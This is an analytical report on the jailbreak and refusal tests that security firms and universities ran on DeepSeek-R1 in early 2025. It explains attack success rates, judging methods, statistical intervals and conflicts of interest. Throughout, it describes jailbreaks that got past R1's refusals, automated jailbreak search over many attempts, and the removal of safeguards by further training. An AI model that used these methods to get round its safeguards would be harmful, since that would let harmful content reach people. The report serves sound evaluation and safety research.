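# The safety tests that followed the release of DeepSeek-R1, and whether anyone could have controlled their publication

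## What DeepSeek released in January 2025, and how such a model is tested

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company from Hangzhou. It was founded in 2023, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded one of China's leading AI-driven hedge funds, according to Hispanic Engineer. On 20 January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download R1 for free. Over the next few weeks security firms, university groups, a rival laboratory and public authorities in several countries examined it and published their findings, without a common plan or a single body in charge. Much of that work tested how readily R1 would help someone who wanted to do harm.

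### The release and its terms

DeepSeek (2025) put R1 on its website and opened a programming interface through which other companies' software could send R1 questions, at $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek (2025) had announced its phone app on 15 January, when the app ran an earlier model called V3, though SBS's *What is DeepSeek?* dates the app's first appearance to 10 January. From 20 January, people could try R1 in the app or on the website by switching on a "Deep Thinking" mode, as Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reported.

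The company also published R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Such a model is said to have open weights. R1 has 671 billion weights, according to DeepSeek's model card (the descriptive page that accompanies the download), and needs server hardware to run. DeepSeek released six much smaller models alongside it, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by further training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. This procedure is called distillation, and the resulting models are called distilled models.

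R1 carries the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. According to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), the terms in June 2026 allowed anyone to use the model commercially, modify it, distribute it or keep it private, provided they preserved the copyright and licence notices. The terms did not require users to keep any safeguards in place. The distilled models are also subject to some obligations from the licences of the models they were based on, which are Meta's own licence for the Llama versions and Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, for the Qwen versions.

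The first version of the technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covered safety only briefly. It described a late training stage aimed at "helpfulness and harmlessness", and attributed R1's lower score than V3 on a Chinese factual quiz (63.7% against 68.0%) to refusals "after safety RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Its benchmarks included no safety tests, and safety results appeared only in a later version. The model card gave no information on risks and limitations, according to *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a register that grades how open AI models are.

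The paper did report R1's abilities at length. R1, which anyone could download, scored close to OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, which OpenAI kept on its own computers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and o1 solved 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

The wider public noticed R1 about a week after its release, so any safety test of it published in the week of 27 January could count on readers. By that day the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*, and the service had its longest outages in about 90 days. Much of the attention was on cost. The network equipment maker Cisco, whose researchers were among the early testers, repeated a reported training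 cost of about $6 million, a tiny fraction of what American companies were spending. Ivan Feinseth, a market analyst, thought such low costs called into question the hundreds of billions of dollars committed to US firms, according to a client note quoted by Ashe News Daily. Alibaba released a new flagship model on 29 January, during the New Year holiday, and 德闻 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, took the odd timing as a sign that DeepSeek was also putting pressure on its Chinese competitors.

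### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

The app, the website and the programming interface are all hosted services, meaning that the model runs on the developer's computers and users send questions to it. This lets the developer add an external filter, which checks questions and answers separately from the model. DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system, and Guo and colleagues describe it in the later version of their paper. After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the service sends the question, R1's answer and eleven written safety standards to the older model V3. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of the standards, and the system uses the result to determine whether to retract the exchange.

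None of this machinery comes with the download. Someone who runs R1 on their own hardware gets only the model's trained tendency to refuse. They can add their own filter, as Guo and colleagues recommend for companies offering R1 to customers, or run the model without one. They can also train the model further until its refusals weaken, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

Readers of any test of "DeepSeek" therefore need to know which version was tested. A test through the app measures R1 together with the filter, while a test on downloaded weights measures R1 alone. The distilled models are built on other companies' models, and Guo and colleagues put them through no reinforcement learning, so they never went through R1's harmlessness stage.

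The two forms of release also differ in what the developer can do afterwards. DeepSeek can quickly change its hosted service for every user, but published weights are files on other people's machines. Unsloth AI, a company that adapts models, put up its own converted copy of R1 as *DeepSeek-R1-BF16*, under the same MIT licence, and the chip maker NVIDIA offered R1 from its own computers under its own terms of service. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has shown 1.21 million downloads for R1 and 2.47 million for one of the distilled models, over an unstated period. If DeepSeek deleted its originals, all these copies would still work, and the MIT licence has no clause for recalling them. In remarks that 德才 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle on 27 January, Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, pointed out that the small versions run on ordinary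 home computers, out of sight of any central control.

### How a refusal test works

Most of the early tests of R1 were refusal tests. The tester begins by choosing a set of harmful requests, often from a public collection. The most widely used collection is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which is based on the usage policies of four AI companies. It has 400 text requests and 110 that involve an image. Of the text requests, 200 stand on their own, 100 refer to a passage of background material, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. A single overall score therefore combines copyright requests with very different ones, such as those about weapons or computer crime. Many testers use only a sample of the requests. Cisco's researchers drew 50 of the 400 at random.

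Next the tester sends the requests, either plainly or with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. A person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with written instructions then judges each answer. Finally the tester computes the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

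The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on how the answers are judged, as an invented example shows. A tester sends a model 20 harmful requests in plain form. The model refuses 17 and answers 3, a rate of 15%. The tester then sends the same 20 requests with a jailbreak. A program searches the answers for phrases like "I cannot help with that" and finds none in 14 of them, a rate of 70%. A language model then checks whether each of those 14 answers does what the request asked for. It counts only 9 that do, because the other 5 ramble or change the subject, so the rate for the same set of answers drops to 45%.

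Real gaps can be far wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models, none of them DeepSeek's. One method succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases when answers were scored by searching for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language-model judge looked for specific and convincing content. Many of the answers counted in the higher figure neither refused nor helped. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that either judge is correct, since a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Finding out requires someone to label the individual answers independently.

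The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 0.01, this chance is 1% for a single try and about 60% for 90 tries, although the model is no weaker on the ninetieth try than on the first. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate over individual attempts, while Cisco's researchers counted the share of requests for which their automated search found a jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the permitted length of an answer could change the rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple phrase search.

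Attack success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. As they point out, a new drug would not be better just because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old drug's three-year rate. They find that similarly mismatched comparisons are common in published work on jailbreaks. The safest comparison is between models that one team tested with the same requests, number of tries and judge, and even that holds only for the kind of attack tested.

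### Willingness, correctness and uplift

An attack success rate measures how often a model answers when it should have refused, regardless of whether the answer is any good. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against OpenAI's GPT-4, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then built a stricter automatic judge, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is. They compared several automatic judges with human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases overrated answers by 0.48 on average, while their own judge was off by about 0.01.

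They also found a reason for the gap. Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so a tester may get an answer of poor quality. Still, a judge of this kind may rate a fluent but false answer as "convincing". On technical subjects, only someone who knows the field can tell whether an answer is correct. If a specialist checked the 9 passing answers in the invented example and found 4 of them correct, the share of requests with a correct harmful answer would be 20%, compared with 70% from the phrase search. The difference may be smaller for reasoning models. Guo and colleagues concede in the later version of their paper that R1's stronger reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable once a jailbreak has succeeded.

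Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what search engines and textbooks already give. Correct answers alone do not establish it. A refusal test cannot measure uplift because no one attempts the same task without the model. An uplift study gives two comparable groups of people the same task, using a harmless substitute if the real task is dangerous. One group works with the usual sources, the other also has the model, and the researchers compare how far each group gets.

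Test collections differ in how closely they measure uplift. Mazeika and colleagues looked for requests with "differential harm", where a model would help more than a search engine could, but they required only a significant portion of HarmBench to meet that standard. Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A model could answer all of them and save its user little more than an hour on each. Conversely, a model that refuses 19 requests in 20 scores only 5%, but the uplift may be serious if its one answer supplies a step that beginners usually fail at.

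### Publishing a score, a request or an answer

Souly and colleagues chose such easy questions so that researchers could publish the models' answers without creating an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A safety test can create such a risk, and its size depends on which parts of the test the tester publishes.

Publishing a model's score can at most help someone find a compliant model. Publishing the test requests adds little risk when they come from a collection that is already public, such as HarmBench. Publishing the exact wording of a working jailbreak is riskier, because any reader can then repeat the attack. The developer of a hosted service can respond by changing the model or the filter, but the same wording will keep working on downloaded weights for as long as anyone has a copy. A correct, detailed answer on a dangerous subject is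 the most hazardous thing to publish, because readers can use it without the model.

If testers withhold the requests and answers, outsiders cannot check whether a rate of 70% reflects useful help or 14 replies that merely lacked an apology. Nguyen and colleagues note that a fair comparison of two judges requires both to score the same saved answers. Careful testers keep those answers private when they concern the most dangerous subjects.

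## What security firms found between late January and mid-February 2025

Most of the first published tests of R1 came from computer security companies. At least nine of them reported how R1, or one of its distilled versions, handled harmful requests, and all nine got past the model's refusals. Five gave success rates, but only Cisco and Qualys also said how many requests they had sent. Two more firms, Wiz and Wallarm, found flaws in DeepSeek's database and chatbot instead.

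### The first reports, 27 to 30 January

KELA, an Israeli company that tracks cybercrime, published the earliest report, *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), dated 27 January. Its testers used DeepSeek's chat interface, so they were testing R1 together with any filter DeepSeek was running that day. They obtained answers on malicious software, explosives and toxins. SecurityWeek noted that some of their jailbreaks dated from early 2023 and had worked on ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked them.

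KELA published individual examples of jailbreaks that worked. It did not say how many requests its testers made or how many R1 refused, so readers could not tell how often the jailbreaks succeeded. In one example, R1 produced a table of private contact details and salaries for ten senior OpenAI employees, which GPT-4o refused to do. KELA counted this as a privacy failure but added that the details appeared to be false, because DeepSeek has no access to OpenAI's records.

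Two days later Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. DeepSeek's chatbot gave inaccurate answers, or none, to 83% of NewsGuard's questions about the news. This figure measures accuracy and can't be compared with a jailbreak rate, because declining to answer counts as a failure in NewsGuard's audit but as the desired result in a refusal test.

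On 30 January the American firm HiddenLayer published its own assessment, *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025). The team tested R1 by hand and with the firm's automated attack tool. They were surprised at how well old jailbreaks worked, including one from two years earlier that newer models mostly resist. The automated tool succeeded in six categories of a standard industry list of weaknesses, but the team gave no success rates. Refusals could also depend on the language. R1 would not give the location of Tiananmen Square when asked in English, but did when asked in Chinese.

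Martin and colleagues wrote for companies considering installing R1, so they examined the downloaded files as well as the model's answers. They found nothing overtly malicious in DeepSeek's code, but running the model required users to let outside code execute on their machines, and altered copies might contain harmful code. A search for R1 on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models. Martin and colleagues advised against using R1 in any live product, even on a company's own hardware, until other testers had examined it further.

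On the same day, Unit 42, the research arm of the American firm Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. Its researchers tried three jailbreak techniques, two of which they had recently made public, across seven scenarios. All three techniques worked. The researchers reported high success rates but gave no figures.

Unit 42 had tested one of the largest distilled models, and saw "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently". But there were good reasons to expect a difference, because the distilled models had neither R1's harmlessness training nor DeepSeek's filter. The largest distilled model, however, started from a Llama model that Meta had trained for safety. If Unit 42 tested that one, the web-hosted versions could have been either safer or less safe than the model it tested.

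The researchers also reported that the model refused a plain request for a fraudulent email. Under one of the jailbreaks, its first answer was too general to be of practical use, and it gave details only after further questions, so a tester who stopped at the first answer would have recorded a different result. Unit 42 accepted that much of the information was already online, but argued that a model could still help a beginner by putting it together in usable form. None of the firms tested this claim about uplift by comparing people working with and without the model.

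### Cisco's test of 31 January

The test that drew the most attention appeared on 31 January. Its six researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated search for a jailbreak that would work on each one. They set the models to temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token, so that repeating the test should give nearly the same answers. A program then checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

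The search succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests. Cisco contrasted this with rival models' results in a chart, from which journalists took the other figures. Futurism reported attack success rates of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for GPT-4o was 86%, but TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist.

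Other reports got details of the test wrong. Wccftech credited the 50 tests to a different firm, Adversa AI. In *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote in Fortune that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. They had actually taken 50 harmful requests and searched for a jailbreak for each. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

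Four days later, the same six people published a technical paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025). It again reported 100% for DeepSeek on 50 HarmBench requests, and its rates for Llama, GPT-4o and Claude match those in Cisco's chart. The sample came from HarmBench's self-contained requests, which include no copyright requests. If the blog post describes the same sample, as seems likely, none of the 100% came from R1 reciting song lyrics or book chapters.

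According to the paper, the search generated 240 attempts for each request under its standard settings, and the researchers counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Nguyen and colleagues give the arithmetic for repeated attempts, which applies here. If each attempt independently had only a 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 240 attempts would be 1 − 0.982²⁴⁰, or about 98.7%, and the chance of succeeding on all 50 requests would be slightly better than even. Real attempts are not independent, and R1 may well have complied after far fewer attempts. But a score of 100% does not mean that R1 answers every harmful request on the first attempt.

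### What 50 requests can show

Fifty requests are a small sample, and the comparison with other models depends on how much the results could have varied by chance. If the search would succeed against R1 on a share r of all such requests, the chance of it succeeding on 50 drawn at random is r⁵⁰. That chance is about 0.5% if r is 90%, which would make 50 successes out of 50 very surprising, but about 61% if r is 99%.

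The exact 95% interval contains every value of r for which a result at least as extreme as the observed one has a probability of at least 2.5%. For 50 successes in 50, the lower limit solves r⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 0.929. The true rate for R1 could therefore be between about 93% and 100%. The same calculation for the other models gives the intervals below. The rate for Gemini comes from Sabbaghi and colleagues.

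| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | Requests resisted | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 2 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 7 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 18 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 32 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 37 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

R1's interval lies far above o1-preview's and overlaps most of Llama's. If all the models faced the same 50 requests, they can be compared more directly. R1 resisted none, so it differed from Llama only on the two requests that Llama resisted. If the two models were equally weak, each of these differences would be as likely to favor R1 as Llama, and both would favor the same model half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. The test therefore gives no good reason to call R1 weaker than Llama.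 GPT-4o resisted seven requests, and seven tosses all match only once in 64 times, which is fair evidence of a real difference between it and R1. With o1-preview, which resisted 37, chance can be ruled out.

Llama 3.1 405B was then Meta's largest model and, like R1, had open weights. A company choosing between the two could learn very little from Cisco's test about which would refuse more. An early commenter on the blog post also pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o did not do much better than R1 in the chart.

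Cisco's method section lists the OpenAI model as o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, but its discussion of the results refers to o1. Many news reports, including SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, also gave 26% as the rate for o1. The finished o1, whose mathematics and science scores R1 had nearly matched, may have been more or less resistant.

The rate itself is also uncertain. Sabbaghi and colleagues reported 56% for o1-preview, more than twice the figure in the blog post. With 50 requests, 56% has an interval of about 41% to 70%, which does not overlap the interval for 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A stronger version of the attack is a more likely explanation. Across the nine attacks or variants listed in the paper, the rate runs from 6% to 56% for o1-preview and from 34% to 96% for Llama. R1 is clearly weaker than o1-preview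 even if the rate for o1-preview is 56%, but any single rate for a model also depends on the strength of the attack used. The researchers lacked the time and resources to run more than their best attack on DeepSeek, so there is no such range for R1.

### Whether cheap training caused the weakness

To explain R1's result, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, namely reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The experiment could not test this idea, because the finished models it compared came from five companies and differed in size, data, safety training and filters as well as in training method. To isolate the method, the researchers would have needed two versions of one model that differed only in how they were trained. The nearest thing available was DeepSeek's V3, which shares R1's base model, but they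 did not report a result for it.

The results they did report count against the suggestion. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, the o1 models also learned to reason by reinforcement learning and write a long chain of thought before answering. Yet o1-preview resisted attacks better than any other model in Cisco's chart. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses neither method in this way and had a far larger training budget than the $6 million reported for R1, did about as badly as R1. If the researchers tested the full R1, distillation cannot explain the result, because DeepSeek used distillation to make the smaller models from R1.

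Protection added around a model seems to matter more. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran the same attack on Cygnet, which is derived from a small Llama and has a strict safety filter, and it succeeded on 2% of requests. They had tested the large Llama without the separate filter Meta supplies for it.

Another American firm, Promptfoo, had meanwhile produced evidence that DeepSeek's methods did not prevent it from training a model to refuse requests. For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Promptfoo's Webster sent R1 1,360 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. R1 refused about 85% of them, usually with a stock statement and no visible reasoning, but simple changes of wording got round the refusals. Webster guessed that DeepSeek had shaped the model's behaviour only as much as it needed to satisfy the Chinese authorities.

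DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, came close to the same view in a remark to *WIRED* that TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* repeated. He thought the investment had perhaps not gone into safety. This claim differs from the one in Cisco's blog post and is more plausible, because a company can fund or neglect safety work whatever it spends on training. But none of the firms had direct evidence of what DeepSeek spent on safety.

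### Five more reports

Enkrypt AI (2025), a security company in Boston, announced on 31 January that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content. The company's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) put R1's rate at 45%, which implies about 4% for o1. It also described R1 as 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o, which implies a rate of 18% for GPT-4o.

Ratios like this are unreliable when the lower rate is close to zero. Enkrypt AI gave no sample sizes, but if it had sent each model 100 requests, four successes against o1 would have an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. Even with R1 fixed at 45%, the ratio could be anything from about 4.5 to 40. R1 would still be clearly worse than o1, but the ratio in the headline would mean little.

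Some of the other labels in Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) were harsher than the figures behind them. The report rated R1's toxicity "high" based on a 6.68% success rate. It also called the model highly biased because 83% of its bias tests succeeded, but added that GPT-4o and o1 showed similar bias.

Qualys, a Californian security company, gave the fullest account of its sample. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, reported that 58% of 885 attacks, using 18 kinds of jailbreak, succeeded. The margin for chance is about three percentage points either way. However, Qualys tested the distilled model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama, which is about one eightieth the size of R1. The article's subtitle still described the test as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model".

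Bachwani also reported that the model failed 61% of 891 questions asked without the jailbreaks, a slightly higher rate than with them, but the two tests measured different things. The 891 questions covered 16 categories, including factual errors, legal information and encouraging users to rely too much on AI, so a failure was not necessarily dangerous. A second language model judged the answers, and Bachwani did not report checking its judgments against those of human raters.

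Adversa AI, an Israeli firm, also published on 31 January. Its *DeepSeek Jailbreak's* covers four types of jailbreak, with one example of each, and all four examples worked on the R1 chatbot. Even if the four had been a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would start at about 40%. The firm warned that its assessment was "not an exhaustive ranking", but its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, told *WIRED* that every method had worked flawlessly and that many had been public for years.

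Promptfoo's main report, Sauter's *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?*, is undated. Sauter tested R1 through an API and listed failure rates for ten subjects, from 57% for weapons to 78% for disinformation campaigns. R1 did worst on these ten subjects, so their average would overstate its overall failure rate. Sauter gave no sample sizes but published the test settings, and Promptfoo's tool is open source, so others could run a similar test.

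AppSOC, another American firm, was the last to publish, on 11 February. Its *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* reported failure rates of 91% for jailbreaking and 93% for malicious software. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Security Testers Uncover ‘Pandora’s Box’ of Cyberthreats* gave two figures for what looks like the same malicious software test, 98.8% for malware and 86.7% for virus code. Their average is 92.75%, so AppSOC may have combined them. AppSOC said that it had tested "a version" of R1 and that results might differ for others, so it is unclear whether this was the full model.

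AppSOC also gave R1 an overall risk score of 8.3 out of 10, only part of which came from jailbreaks. Another component, the compliance score, depends partly on where a model's publisher is located. AppSOC gave R1 a 9.0 for compliance and cited DeepSeek's Chinese origin among its reasons. The same model from a publisher in California would have received a lower risk score, even if it responded to every request in the same way.

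The table lists the nine reports by date. "Not stated" in the third column means that the firm named R1 but did not say how it accessed the model.

| Firm and country | Date in 2025 | Version tested | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA, Israel | 27 January | R1 in the chat interface | Not stated | Single examples | Old and newer jailbreaks worked |
| HiddenLayer, US | 30 January | R1, access not stated | Not stated | Single examples and the firm's own tool | Old jailbreaks worked; successful attacks in six categories |
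| Unit 42, US | 30 January | A large distilled model | Seven scenarios | Single examples | All three techniques worked |
| Cisco with the University of Pennsylvania, US | 31 January | R1, access not stated | 50 HarmBench requests | Share of requests for which a search found a jailbreak | 100% |
| Enkrypt AI, US | 31 January | R1, access not stated | Not stated | Share of tests that succeeded | Harmful content 45%, insecure code 78%, toxicity 6.68%, bias 83% |
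| Qualys, US | 31 January | Distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights | 885 attacks; 891 questions | Share failed, with a language model as judge | 58%; 61% |
| Adversa AI, Israel | 31 January | R1 chatbot | Four jailbreaks | One example of each | All four worked |
| Promptfoo, US | Undated | R1 through a programming interface | Not stated | Share failed, for the ten weakest subjects | 57% to 78% |
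| AppSOC, US | 11 February | "A version" of R1 | Not stated | Share failed, by category | Jailbreaking 91%, malware 93%, toxicity 68% |

According to the reports, known jailbreaks worked on R1 and models distilled from it, but the reported rates differ. Researchers at Spanish universities, using yet another method, found unsafe answers in only about 12% of cases.

### The firms' commercial interest

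All of these firms sell products or services for testing or protecting AI systems, and most said so in their reports. KELA's report ended with an offer of a free trial of its testing platform, and Bachwani's with a 30-day trial of the Qualys product that had produced the results. Cisco concluded that businesses should use "third-party guardrails", which it sells. Several readers objected in the comments under Cisco's post. One thought Cisco had a corporate agenda to diminish DeepSeek, and another thought it was siding with the big American developers against a newcomer.

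The objection has some merit. A security firm gains customers when a famous model looks dangerous, and gains little by reporting that a model held up well. It also chooses the attack, the categories and the headline. This may be why so many of the reports lead with the largest number, and why several base their conclusions about DeepSeek on a small distilled model or a handful of examples. Firms that tested R1 and found nothing alarming may have published nothing, although no such case is known.

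Commercial interest is less likely to explain the basic finding. KELA, HiddenLayer and Adversa AI all reported within five days that jailbreaks from the early days of ChatGPT still worked, and a false claim would have been easy to expose because anyone could download R1 and check. Not every firm drew the conclusion that would most help its sales, either. Sauter wrote that the results "should not necessarily deter usage" of R1, as long as companies added the kind of protections they would need for any model.

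Cisco's figures were also embarrassing for American companies, with Llama at 96% and GPT-4o at 86%, and Cisco later ran the same kind of test on those companies directly. *Proprietary Problems* reports its attacks on 15 closed models, first with single messages and then in longer conversations. The success rate rose from 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from under 3% to 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, the highest rate was almost 93%, against the French model Mistral Large-2, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cisco sells protection for all of these models, so it has an interest in showing that AI in general is unsafe. That is a reason to doubt its advice on what to buy, but it doesn't give Cisco a motive to single out DeepSeek.

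In February 2025, *Illusory Safety*, by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, reported that further training could easily remove R1's safeguards with little loss in the quality of its answers. The same was true of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to retrain. FAR.AI, which had no security product to sell, thus confirmed that R1's safeguards were weak, but contradicted the suggestion in much of the coverage that this set DeepSeek apart.

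## What university researchers found, and why the figures differ

University groups began publishing on R1 in the same week as most of the security firms, and usually sent it far more requests. The share of unsafe answers they reported ranges from zero to 100%, depending on the test. Several groups also tested V3, which Cisco's experiment did not include, so they were better able to see how R1's reasoning training had affected its safety.

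### Two Spanish comparisons with o3-mini

The first academic comparison came from Mondragon University in the Basque Country and the University of Seville. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent the same 1,260 unsafe requests to R1 and to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The team's own program had generated the requests in November 2024, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and unknown, and the researchers then read all the unsafe and unknown ones.

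University researchers confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (11.98%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19%). With samples this large, chance cannot explain the gap. They also judged R1's unsafe answers to be more detailed, while many of o3-mini's were borderline. The figure for R1 is probably too low, because nobody checked the 1,096 answers that GPT-3.5 had marked as safe. If 5% of those were unsafe, R1's rate would be about 16%.

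The "R1" in this test was the distilled version with 70 billion weights, because the full model would not run on the team's server. Requests to it were not filtered. OpenAI ran o3-mini on its own computers, and its service rejected 565 of the requests (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues counted those rejections as safe answers, so they were comparing R1 without a filter to o3-mini with one.

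The published counts give some idea of how much the filter mattered. Of the 695 requests that passed it, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or 2.2%. To match R1's total without the filter, o3-mini would also have had to answer 136 of the 565 blocked requests unsafely, which is 24%, or 11 times its rate on the rest. So o3-mini was probably safer than R1 even without the filter, but the tenfold difference applies to OpenAI's whole service, including the filter.

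A few weeks later, researchers from the same two universities got very different figures. In *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*, Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025) had ten people question the models by hand in Spanish and adapt to each reply. They tested the hosted version of R1 on DeepSeek's own website. In the safety tests, R1 failed in 14 of 30 conversations (46.7%) and o3-mini in 73 of 208 (35.1%). R1's sample was small because DeepSeek's servers were often overloaded, and its exact 95% interval runs from 28% to 66%, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. R1 did better in the bias tests, failing in 3 of 27 conversations, compared with 27 of 125 for o3-mini.

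Human testers made o3-mini fail about 30 times as often as the fixed requests had. OpenAI had released o3-mini in the meantime and may have changed the filter, which could explain part of the increase.

### Was R1 less safe than V3?

The earliest comparison of R1 with V3 in Chinese came in February from China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used CHiSafetyBench, a set of questions that follows a Chinese government standard for AI services. The questions cover discrimination, content that violates official values, business misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and services with especially high security needs.

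In the first part, the model has to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions. R1 got 71.41% right and V3 got 84.17%. The widest gap was in violation of values, where R1 scored 64.91% and V3 scored 91.98%. R1 did better in the second part, which consists of risky questions that a model ought to refuse. It refused 67.60% of them, while V3 refused 59.83%. The team classed 0.43% of V3's answers as harmful and none of R1's.

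Zhang and colleagues described R1's multiple-choice result as a notable decline in safety, but failing to identify risky content is not the same as helping someone do harm. The format may also have lowered R1's score, if replies that chose none of the options were marked wrong. In one published example, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 chose no option and instead stated the Chinese government's position, which the team called a safe response. This standard of safety is far from HarmBench's, under which an opinion about who owns a reef would hardly count as harmful.

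A Canadian-led team found R1 less safe than V3 in English. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested the models for the safety chapter of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a long study of R1's reasoning. They sent each model 200 HarmBench requests in plain form. Llama-Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged 30.0% of R1's answers and 18.0% of V3's. It flagged 13.5% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% of those from Google's Gemma 2 9B, both much smaller models.

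The percentages for each subject imply that R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. Half of that difference came from 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where Llama-Guard flagged 13 of R1's answers and one of V3's. Both models did badly on misinformation, where R1 gave 20 harmful answers to 34 requests and V3 gave 17. Marjanović and colleagues thought the overall gap raised questions about how reasoning training affects safety. But R1 and V3 also had different safety training, and a gap in one subject could simply mean that R1's safety training covered that subject poorly.

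Two more teams compared the models on larger sets of test prompts. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, following the same government standard as China Unicom. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, used several cybersecurity tests and AIR-Bench, whose 5,694 requests cover risks named in government regulations and company policies. The table gives the share of answers each team classed as unsafe or harmful. The figures for Ying's team are averages over four categories.

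| Test | Jailbreak used | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, risky questions in Chinese | No | 0% | 0.4% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | No | 22% | 9% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | No | 62% | 13% |
| Marjanović and colleagues, 200 HarmBench requests | No | 30% | 18% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 5,694 AIR-Bench requests | No | 48% | 61% |
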